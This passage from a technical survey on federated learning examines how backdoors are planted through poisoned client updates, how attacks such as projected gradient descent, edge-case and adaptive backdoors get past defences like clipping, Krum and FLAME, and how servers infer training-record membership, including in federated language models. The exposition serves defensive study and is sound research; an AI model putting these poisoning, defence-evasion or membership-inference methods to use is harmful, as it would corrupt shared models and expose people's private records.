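3. The server sets $S$ to the median length of all the updates in the round, including those it has just discarded, and clips the remaining ones to that bound. The bound therefore shrinks along with honest updates as training converges.
4. It averages the clipped models and adds random Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation proportional to $S$.

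Earlier filters sorted the updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. This removed honest updates when nobody was attacking. It could also fail against an attacker who inserted several backdoors at once, because the updates for one backdoor might end up in the same cluster as the honest updates. Requiring a single cluster that contains a majority of the updates avoids both problems if the honest updates are similar enough to form one.

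FLAME assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. It acknowledges that no filter can catch every backdoored model, since the attacker controls both the angle and the length of its update. The filter is meant to remove the models with large angles, which have the strongest effect, and the noise is meant to counter the backdoors that remain. FLAME formally proves how much noise is enough only for linear models and relies on experiments for neural networks.

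### When honest updates differ

The one-parameter example has so far been easy for these rules because the nine honest updates were identical. Suppose instead that the clients' data are non-IID and the honest updates are −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which still average 0. The attacker now sends 2, the same as one of the honest clients.

| Rule | Change when honest clients all send 0 and the attacker sends 20 | Change when honest updates range from −2 to 2 and the attacker sends 2 |
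|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 0.2 |
| Norm clipping at 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Krum | 0 | 0.5 |

When updates are spread out, the median and trimmed mean give the attacker slightly more influence than plain averaging does. The trimmed mean drops one of the two updates of 2 and keeps the other. Krum doesn't pick the malicious update, but that update makes the positive side more crowded, so Krum picks the honest client's update of 0.5. These changes are small, but a patient attacker can repeat them.

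The same rules can also suppress updates from honest clients. In the earlier example of nine updates of 0 and one of 20, the tenth client could be an honest children's hospital whose patient data justify a change of 20. The server would receive the same ten numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers could treat the hospital differently from the attacker. Clipping would cut the hospital's influence to a tenth, and the median, trimmed mean and Krum would remove it.

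Hu and colleagues describe the same dilemma for filters that amplify suspicious features of an update before looking for outliers. Strong amplification makes the filter reject honest clients with unusual data, while weak amplification lets stealthy backdoors through. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from decentralised learning, where participants exchange models without a server. If a participant's data are mostly of one class, its updates push the model towards that class, and its neighbours can mistake them for a backdoor aimed at that class. An attacker can also exploit the differences between honest clients' data without sending abnormal updates. In the "mimic" attack that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe, malicious clients copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight and everyone else's too little.

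Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Krum can even strengthen a backdoor attack. Late in training, honest updates are noisy and far apart, so an update that stays close to the current global model may be nearer to each of them than they are to one another. The attacker trains a backdoored model that stays close to the global model and submits it from every client it controls. If Krum selects this model, the server adopts it without averaging in honest updates that would dilute the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it up.

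Krum can select a malicious update, as in this example with ten weights and ten clients. Each of nine honest clients raises a different one of the first nine weights by 3. The attacker raises only the tenth, which controls the backdoor, by 2. The squared distance between two honest updates is $9 + 9 = 18$, but the attacker's update is only $9 + 4 = 13$ from each of them. Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours, so the attacker scores $7 \times 13 = 91$ and each honest client scores $13 + 6 \times 18 = 121$. Krum selects the malicious update because it has the lowest score, and the backdoor weight rises by the full 2, whereas plain averaging would have raised it by 0.2. The coordinate-wise median would have blocked the backdoor, but it would also have discarded all the honest clients' changes, because only one client changes each weight.

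### Why convergence guarantees do not rule out backdoors

Most of the theorems about these rules concern untargeted attacks, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call "compromise" attacks in *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*. The early experiments had the same focus. Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 40 clients, 5% of which had swapped labels (0 for 9, 1 for 8 and so on). Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median. This is good evidence that the median resists untargeted attacks, but the experiment did not test backdoors.

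One common kind of guarantee limits how far the server's result can be from the honest average. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves such a bound for a slight variant of Krum. The squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' own mean squared distance from that average, where

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

For ten clients and one attacker, $\kappa = 6.75$. In the ten-weight example, each honest update is at a squared distance of 8 from the honest average, so the bound allows a squared distance of up to 54. The malicious update is at a squared distance of 5, closer than any honest update, so a bound that excluded it would exclude every honest update too. The variant of Krum in the theorem would select the malicious update.

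Other guarantees concern the loss. For convex losses, Yin and colleagues bound how far the trained model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible one. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, they show only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. A model can satisfy either guarantee and still have a backdoor, because both quantities are averages over the honest data distribution, where triggered inputs may be very rare. If one input in a million contains the trigger and the backdoor raises the loss on it by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. If the trigger is a hat that only the attacker owns, the average doesn't change.

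Limiting the distance between the aggregate and the honest average may not ensure that training makes progress. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe an attack called inner product manipulation, which works because the median and Krum limit the size of the error but not its direction. If the honest average is 0.1 and the rule allows an error of 0.25, attackers can turn a step forward of 0.1 into a step back of 0.15. The risk grows as honest updates shrink towards the end of training.

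To rule out a backdoor, a defense would have to limit how much malicious clients can change the model's answers to particular inputs. CRFL, a method in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' survey, aims to do this. The server clips the model's weights and adds noise to them during training, then predicts by majority vote among many noisy copies of the model. This certifies that the answer would have been the same without the attack, but only for attacks below a certain size.

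### What the server must see

The rules also differ in how much they reveal to the server. Norm clipping requires only one number per client beyond the sum that secure aggregation provides, while the median requires comparing the clients' values for every weight. Krum also uses one client's update as the global update, so anyone who receives two successive global models can recover that update by subtraction. A cryptographic protocol can hide some of these quantities from the server, but the protocol must still compute them.

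| Rule | What the server must see | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Only the sum of the updates | No malicious clients |
| Norm clipping | The length of each update, then the sum of the clipped updates | A bound that suits honest updates |
| Median and trimmed mean | Every coordinate of every update | An honest majority with similar data; for the trimmed mean, also a limit on the malicious share |
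| Krum and Multi-Krum | The distance between every pair of updates, then the selected update or the average of those selected | $2f + 2 < n$, with honest updates close together |
| FLTrust | A reference update, each client's angle to it and length, then the weighted sum | Clean root data that resemble the clients' data |
| FLAME | The angle between every pair of local models and the length of each update, then the sum of the accepted, clipped updates | An honest majority whose models form one cluster |

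## Do backdoors still work under realistic conditions and against defences?

Norm clipping is the robust aggregation rule that conflicts least with privacy. If clipping stopped backdoors in practice, the server would have little reason to inspect individual updates. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether clipping stops them, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in their experimental setups.

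### Clipping and noise on real handwriting

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested two simple defences on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits sorted by writer. Each of the 3,383 writers was one client with about 100 images, so the data were non-IID because handwriting varies between people. The server drew 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by certain "target clients" as 1s. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack.

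The attacker adapted model replacement to get past clipping. It knew the server's clipping bound $M$ and the factor $\beta$ by which it would scale up its update. While training the backdoored model, it repeatedly pulled the weights back to within $M/\beta$ of the global model, a technique called projected gradient descent. After scaling, the update had a length of at most $M$, so clipping left it unchanged.

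The attack's success depended heavily on the share of clients that were malicious. A share of 3.3% put about one attacker in every round, and 0.33% put one in every tenth round. The attack weakened as the share fell below 1%. It also became harder as the number of target clients rose from 10 to 50, because the model had to misclassify more styles of handwriting and honest clients had correct examples that could counteract the attack.

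For most of training, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 therefore left nearly all honest ones unchanged. The limit still stopped the backdoor, even with an attacker in every round, and barely affected main-task accuracy. In an average over 30 equally weighted clients, an update of length 3 moves the global model by only 0.1.

A norm bound of 5 was too loose to stop the attack on its own, but adding a little random noise to every weight weakened the backdoor further. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise was smaller than a reasonable privacy guarantee would require. They also warned that stronger attacks might be possible under a norm bound, especially if the attacker can plan over several rounds.

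### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients lack

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied with edge-case backdoors, which target natural inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that are rare in the training and test data. Formally, a set of examples is a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it has probability $P(x) \le p$ for some small $p > 0$. The attacker chooses the labels for these inputs. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with probability zero because a defender can recognise those more easily.

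They built such a set for each of five tasks:

| Task | Clients (per round) | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
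| Reddit word prediction | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering next word |

The image data were non-IID, with each client receiving an uneven mix of classes. Wang and colleagues divided the tweets at random and gave each Reddit client one real user's posts.

An attacker can check how rare its examples are by running ordinary data through a trained model and recording the activations in the second-to-last layer. It fits a probability distribution to these activations, with one cluster per class, and keeps the candidates that have low probability under it as edge-case examples. It then mixes them with ordinary examples. Using too few edge-case examples makes the backdoor weak. Using only edge-case examples can also weaken it, and increases the norm of the update.

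Wang and colleagues tried three attacks of increasing power. The weakest changed only the client's data. The second used projected gradient descent to keep the attacker's model close to the global model, and the third also scaled up the update. They tested the attacks on photographs, digits and tweets against norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and weak noise. One attacker took part every ten rounds.

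The two stronger attacks got past all five defences. The data-only attack also worked against norm clipping and the geometric median, probably because the attacker could insert the backdoor gradually. It failed on photographs against Krum and Multi-Krum, which rejected its long updates. On tweets, it got past Multi-Krum but not Krum.

These results favour the attacker because Wang and colleagues adjusted the permitted distance from the global model to suit the defence. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median until they reduced their usual distance. A real attacker would have to know or guess which defence the server was using. The CIFAR-10 backdoor test was also small, with 49 photographs of planes that the researchers rotated to make 196.

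The defences that did work also harmed honest clients with unusual data. In one experiment, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes. Krum never selected their updates, and Multi-Krum did so only when several of these clients were in the same round. Stronger noise stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy, most of all on the Southwest planes.

### The link to adversarial examples

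Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem connecting backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has changed slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies them. The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs) and weight matrices with norm at most 1.

Take all the ordinary inputs and all the edge-case inputs, and write the activations that each one sends into a certain layer as a row of a matrix $X$. Suppose the rows are linearly independent, and let $\rho$ be the smallest singular value of $X$, which measures how far they are from being dependent. Suppose also that a perturbation shorter than $\varepsilon$ is enough to give each edge-case input the attacker's label. Then an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only that layer's weights, from $W$ to some $W'$ with

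$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge-case inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 edge-case inputs and $\rho = 2$, a change of size 0.5 suffices.

The proof constructs $W'$ so that the layer's output on ordinary inputs stays the same, and its output on each edge-case input matches what the original layer would have produced for the perturbed version of that input. The later layers are unchanged, so they turn this matching output into the attacker's label. Both requirements are linear equations in the weights. Because the rows of $X$ are independent, the equations have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies the bound.

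The contrapositive of the theorem is that robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples. If no backdoored model exists within a distance $r$ of the current weights, then perturbations shorter than $r\rho/\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$ cannot make the model assign the attacker's labels to all the edge-case inputs. Guaranteeing robustness to backdoors is therefore at least as hard as guaranteeing robustness to adversarial examples, which researchers had long tried and failed to do.

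The condition on $X$ is demanding, because the rows can be independent only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are data points, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000. When the condition does hold, a backdoor exists even without adversarial examples, because suitable weights can give the layer any output for each data point, including the output that an ordinary picture of a truck would produce. Adversarial examples only show that the change to the weights can be small. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists, not that a few malicious clients could steer training to it past a robust aggregation rule.

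Detecting a backdoor afterwards is also hard in the worst case. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network disagrees with a correct labelling function on at least one input is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every network. A defender may still be able to find the backdoors that attackers insert in practice.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that studies of poisoning assumed far too many malicious clients. Attack papers commonly let the attacker control up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations, such as Google's Gboard keyboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only alter data and 0.01% for attackers who write their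 own updates, because writing updates requires breaking into each device.

Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At the $25 per phone they suggest, these would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to keep its software working with each new version of the app. They argue that anyone with such a network of phones could make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords.

These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised clients. They also depend on population size. A thousand compromised phones are 0.0001% of a billion users but 1% of an app's 100,000 users.

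The experiments used three datasets with non-IID splits: FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters) with 34,000 clients, a record of shoppers' purchases with 5,000, and CIFAR-10 with 1,000. The server drew 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. All the attacks were untargeted. Some flipped the labels in the malicious clients' data, and others constructed harmful updates directly. One of these direct attacks was new. It trains the model to make more errors, then scales the update to do as much damage as the server's aggregation rule allows.

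Attacks within the realistic limits lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point against norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss was below one point in most settings. Clipping protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules and took far less computation. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the attacks did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and they lowered accuracy under clipping by less than five points.

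Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence is weaker. They measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, the server picks an attacker only about once in 200 rounds, so the model can learn a good deal before the first attack. They acknowledge that one enormous update then prevents any further learning under plain averaging, but the earlier peak still counts. An operator who kept old copies of the model could go back to that peak, but would have to continue training with the attacker still present. They also give inconsistent figures for the damage from such an attack on FEMNIST: a fall in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% in the introduction, but a loss of about two points in the results section.

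These results don't show that backdoors fail at realistic shares of compromised clients. An untargeted attack has to damage the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so every honest update counteracts it, but honest updates do much less to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge the difference in an appendix, where they cite Wang and colleagues and say that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

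For organisations such as banks and hospitals, they tested only altered data, spread over 50 organisations, and found no effect even with plain averaging. They dismissed the stronger attack without an experiment, arguing that consortium members are bound by contract, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared 15 attacks with 17 defences under the same conditions, with all clients taking part in every round. The researchers used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each split among clients once evenly and once with an uneven mix of classes per client.

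The most successful attack on average was one of the simplest. Malicious clients added the same pixel pattern to some of their images, changed the labels and trained normally. Across all the defences, its success rate averaged 73% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. Edge-case backdoors averaged 60% and 41%, and Neurotoxin 52% and 26%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, because the more elaborate attacks have settings that work on one dataset and fail on another. Altering the data alone had failed in the one-round attack of 2018, but here the malicious clients could reinforce the pattern in every round.

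The table below gives the average success rate of seven attacks on MNIST, most of them backdoors, when clients trained for several steps before uploading, as in federated averaging.

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Norm clipping | 91.0% | 68.3% |
| Median | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0% | 54.6% |
| FLTrust | 21.0% | 13.8% |
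| FLAME | 6.3% | 40.3% |

Clipping made almost no difference here, although it had stopped the backdoor in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME worked well on IID data but much worse on non-IID data. FLTrust worked best, but it had the advantage of clean server data that matched the clients' data. The averages can mislead, because an average attack success rate of 20% could mean that most attacks failed and one succeeded completely.

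The attacks in the benchmark did not adapt to the server's response. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, introduced one that does, which removes the need to know the defence in advance. After each round, the malicious client checks whether the new global model contains its backdoor:

1. It trains six small reference models on its own data, three with different amounts of the backdoor and three without it.
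2. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on triggered images.
3. It applies the classifier to the outputs of the new global model. The share of images for which the answer is "backdoored" is a score, $v_t$, between 0 and 1.
4. It averages the score over the last few rounds and sets $\alpha_t$ to one minus that average. It then trains its next update to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}$$

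The first term is the error on the poisoned data, and the second is the distance from the last global model. A low score suggests the server rejected the earlier updates, so $\alpha_t$ rises and the next update stays closer to the global model. When the score is high, the attacker can concentrate on the backdoor. This check is a form of membership inference, because the attacker tests whether its own poisoned examples influenced the model.

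McGaughey and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round with IID data. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 3% to 100% against Krum and from 1% to 83% against Multi-Krum. The ordinary attack succeeded only 51% of the time against plain averaging, so both filters left the model more exposed than no defence. Against the median, the adaptive attack raised the success rate only from 18% to 29%, and on a set of clothing images it did slightly worse than the ordinary attack.

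Some of this success depends on how the attacker measures distance. For each defence, McGaughey and colleagues report the result from the best of three measures. With one of these, cosine similarity, Krum and Multi-Krum still held the attack to about 2%. Another, the Huber loss, worked well against both defences, so an attacker without inside knowledge could choose it from the start. McGaughey and colleagues did not test norm clipping, FLTrust or FLAME. The natural-trigger attack that Herath and colleagues tested in 2026 also penalised distance from the global model and had a similar advantage against Multi-Krum.

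### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Clients (per round) | Malicious share | Data | Aim of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 (30) | 0.33% or 3.3% | Real writers | Backdoor on inputs that honest clients may also have |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 to 80,000 (10 to 100) | One attacker every ten rounds in the defence tests | Mostly non-IID | Backdoor on rare inputs |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 (25 or 50) | Realistic limits of 0.01% and 0.1%; tests up to 10% | Non-IID | Lower overall accuracy |
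| McGaughey and colleagues | 10 (10) | 10% | IID | Backdoor with a pixel pattern |

Sun et al. and Wang et al. reached opposite conclusions about very similar systems. Both trained a digit classifier with 3,383 clients, 30 of them per round, and both ran tests with one attacker every ten rounds. Wang et al. used a tighter clipping bound, 2 instead of 3, although the bounds are not strictly comparable because the networks and training settings differed. The clearest difference is in the inputs under attack. In Sun et al., honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s like those the attacker targeted. The attacker in Wang et al. targeted 7s from Swedish church records, which no honest client had.

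Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving some of the edge-case examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened as honest clients received more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. Clipping therefore works much better when honest clients' training can undo the backdoor. Relying on rare inputs also limits what an edge-case attacker gains, because the backdoor will affect few people, often members of a small group.

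The share of malicious clients matters less for backdoors than the results on untargeted attacks suggest. The 2018 Reddit attack succeeded half the time against plain averaging with 0.01% of clients malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Neurotoxin's backdoor persisted despite norm clipping when the attacker supplied 0.05% of the updates. But none of the experiments described here tested a backdoor against a defence with only 0.01% of clients malicious, so it remains uncertain how well clipping protects a very large network of phones.

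Much of the gap between the older studies and those of 2025 is explained by how often the attackers took part. In the 2025 studies, they could renew the backdoor in every round. The adaptive attack of McGaughey and colleagues also relies on seeing each new global model and responding to it. A phone that takes part only once can't do that, and an attacker with a few phones among millions would see the model only occasionally.

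The benchmark shows that non-IID data make filtering harder, but the adaptive attack defeated Krum and Multi-Krum even on IID data. That attack's setting resembles a consortium of ten hospitals with one dishonest member, although real hospitals' data would differ more from one another. For such a consortium, the assurance that Shejwalkar and colleagues offer is mainly legal, and it depends on being able to trace the backdoor to the member that inserted it.

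## How can a server tell whether a record was used in training?

To trace a backdoor to one hospital in a consortium, the server has to keep each hospital's updates. It can use the same updates to test whether a particular patient's record was in that hospital's training data.

### The traces a record leaves

Training lowers the model's loss on the records a client holds. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label probability $p$. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the model's score for that label has size $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.99 for a picture in the training data and 0.80 for a new picture, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22, and the slope is 20 times steeper for the new picture. The gradient with respect to the model's weights therefore tends to be larger for the new picture too.

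Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured the length of the gradient for records in a dataset of shoppers' purchases. It fell during training for records in the training data, but not for other records. They argue that the gradient can reveal whether a record was used in training even when the model does well on new data. A network may have millions of weights and far fewer training records, so it can fit each record individually.

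The paper's tests on centrally trained models support this. DenseNet, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, correctly labelled 82% of new pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. An attacker who used only its outputs identified members with 67.7% accuracy (the paper's introduction gives 54.5%), and one who also used the gradients reached 74.3%. ResNet, with 1.7 million weights, had a similar gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data, but the gradient attack reached only 64.3%. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model protects its training data.

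A federated server can also look for a record's effect on the update. Each training step on a record moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that record, and a client's update is roughly the sum of these movements. Suppose a client has 1,000 records whose movements are equally large and at right angles to one another. The cosine between the update and any one record's direction is then $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. In a model with a million weights, the cosine between the update and a random direction would typically be only about 0.001.

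Real records are harder to tell apart because similar records push a client's update in similar directions. If a client has many pictures of cats, its update will also point partly in the direction of a cat picture that the client doesn't have.

### A simple test

The server can turn this into a test for one record and one client:

1. In round $t$, it computes the gradient of the loss on the candidate record at the global model $G^t$, and reverses its sign to get the direction $v_t$ in which training on the record would move the weights.
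2. It takes the client's update $u_t$ and computes the cosine $s_t = \dfrac{u_t \cdot v_t}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}$.
3. It repeats this in every round the client joins and averages the scores.
4. It computes the same average for several thousand records that it knows the client doesn't have, such as records created after training ended. It sets the threshold so that only one in a thousand of these scores above it.
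5. If the candidate scores above the threshold, the server concludes that the client trained on it.

A server can detect members much more reliably by averaging scores over many rounds. Suppose the scores in each round are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the mean is 0.01 for non-members and 0.03 for members. With one round, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% is 0.072, and only about 2% of members exceed it. If the server averages 25 independent rounds, the standard deviation falls to 0.004 and the threshold to 0.022, and about 97% of members exceed it.

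The server tests the same record against a similar model each round, so combining the scores helps less than it would if they were independent. Still, a hospital that joins every round gives the server hundreds of scores to combine, compared with one from a phone that joins once.

### Passive and active attacks

In 2019, Nasr and colleagues published the best-known early tests in a federated system. They trained a neural network to recognise records used in training, rather than relying on a fixed formula. Its inputs were the loss on the candidate record, the model's output and internal activations, and the gradient for each layer, all taken from five rounds.

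Four clients took part, each with a randomly drawn dataset of the same size. Besides CIFAR-100, the researchers used Texas hospital discharge records and the shopping data. They tested an attack by the server, which saw each client's updates, and an attack by one of the clients, which saw only the global model. A client can learn that one of the others has a record, but not which one.

The passive attackers followed the protocol. The active ones used gradient ascent, which means changing the weights to increase the loss on the target record $x$:

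$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. A malicious client uploads the altered weights, while a malicious server sends them out as the global model. If a client has $x$ in its training data, its next round of training brings the loss on $x$ back down sharply. If no client has $x$, the gradient on $x$ keeps growing as the attacker repeats the change. The attacker can target many records at once.

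A malicious server can also isolate a client by sending back that client's own model instead of the average. The client's model then memorises more of its training data because it is no longer averaged with other clients' models.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of each attack, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Data and model | Client, passive | Client, gradient ascent | Server, passive | Server, gradient ascent | Server, isolation | Server, isolation and gradient ascent |
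|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

The server did better than a client in every comparison, and most of its advantage came from just reading the updates. Gradient ascent added about three points to the server's accuracy on each dataset. The tests used only 100 members and 100 non-members, so a difference of that size in any one test could be due to chance, but the gain was consistent across all four.

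The attack was most accurate when the server watched late rounds. On AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier, a passive server that watched five rounds between the 5th and the 25th correctly judged whether a record was used in training 57.4% of the time. Watching five rounds between the 100th and the 300th raised this to 85.1%. Nasr and colleagues suggest that this is because models first learn general features and only later fit unusual records.

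The set-up favoured the attacker in several ways, including by letting it train its attack network on half of the target client's records, already labelled as members. A real server would rarely have such data, but this advantage may not be decisive. In a test on a centrally trained DenseNet, an attacker without labels sorted records into two clusters by their gradients and reached 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for an attacker with labels.

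The small number of clients matters more for attacks by clients. When Nasr and colleagues varied the number of participants, a passive client's attack accuracy on AlexNet fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. These results are relevant to a consortium of four or five hospitals, but they are weak evidence about what one phone could learn from a global model that averages updates from a thousand others.

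### Identifying records with confidence

Average accuracy doesn't show how many records an attacker can identify with confidence. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients in a city of 100,000 people, and the server tests everyone in the city with an attack that is right for 79.2% of the patients and 79.2% of everyone else. It flags 792 patients and 20,592 other people, so fewer than 4% of the people flagged are patients. An attack with a true-positive rate of 67% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 670 patients and 99 other people, so 87% of the people flagged would be patients.

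*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a true-positive rate of that size for an honest-but-curious server. The simple test uses a single threshold for all records, which produces false alarms because some records resemble everyone's data and have high cosine scores with almost every client's update. FedMIA improves on this by setting a different standard for each record, using the other clients to estimate what score the record would have if the target client didn't hold it.

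In each round, the server computes the cosine between the candidate's direction and every client's update. It finds the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the scores for all the clients except the target. It then compares the target's score $s_t$ with them and averages the result over $T$ rounds:

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi\left(\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the target's score is 0.05 and the other clients average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the target is three standard deviations above them and the result for that round is 0.999. If the others average 0.045 with the same standard deviation, the result is 0.69. A high average over all rounds marks the record as a member.

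The method assumes that no two clients have the same record. If two hospitals have treated the same patient, the other hospital's high score makes the target hospital's look less unusual, and the attack may miss the patient. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by removing any non-target client's score that is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the non-target scores. With their usual ten clients, the rule never removes anything, because there are nine such scores and one of nine values can be at most 2.83 standard deviations above their mean.

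They tested the attack with ten clients and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100 and on DermNet, a collection of skin-disease photographs. The table compares the attack's true-positive rate with those of earlier attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, DermNet | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, DermNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the record | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
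| Cosine | 7.3% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Loss over many rounds | 25.3% | 22.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Average cosine | 54.7% | 41.0% | 44.0% | 19.9% |
| FedMIA with cosines | 67.0% | 62.3% | 68.7% | 31.8% |

Averaging the cosine accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-100, and comparing with other clients adds another 12 to 25 points. On DermNet with ResNet18, FedMIA with cosines did no better than tracking the loss, though a version that used losses reached 35.6%.

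Average measures can rank attacks in the wrong order. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. For AlexNet trained on DermNet, the attack that follows the loss had an AUC of 0.94 and FedMIA with cosines had 0.87, yet FedMIA identified almost three times as many members at the strict threshold.

FedMIA generally became more effective as the number of clients rose from 2 to 20, because the server had more scores to compare. In the earlier experiments, the passive client, which could see only the average, became less effective as the number of clients rose. FedMIA also worked better when clients trained for longer between uploads. It was much weaker on image generators, where clients shared short learned prompts instead of whole models. Its true-positive rate there was 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and 4.5%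 on another image collection.

Uneven (non-IID) data also made membership easier to infer. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a client has pictures from only one class, the server can rule out every record from the other classes by its label. Some of the attack's success on non-IID data may therefore come from knowing what kind of data a client has rather than from detecting individual records.

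### Language models

These tests work poorly when clients fine-tune a pretrained large language model. Such a model may nearly converge after one pass through the clients' data, so the server sees little change over time. Different texts also produce similar gradients. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.49 and 0.75 for FedMIA on four language models, with the two larger models close to 0.5.

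They propose an attack called ProjRes (projection residuals), which needs only one update from one client. It exploits the algebra of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In a language model, the input to such a layer is a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). If $X$ has one row per token and $W$ holds the weights, the layer computes

$$Y = XW + b$$

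The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights is then

$$\nabla_W L = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors in the client's batch. Suppose the vectors have three entries and the batch has two tokens, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The columns of the gradient might be $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$. Neither is a token vector, but together they define the plane that contains both tokens. A text containing a token with the vector $(1,0,1)$, which lies outside the plane, can't have been in the batch.

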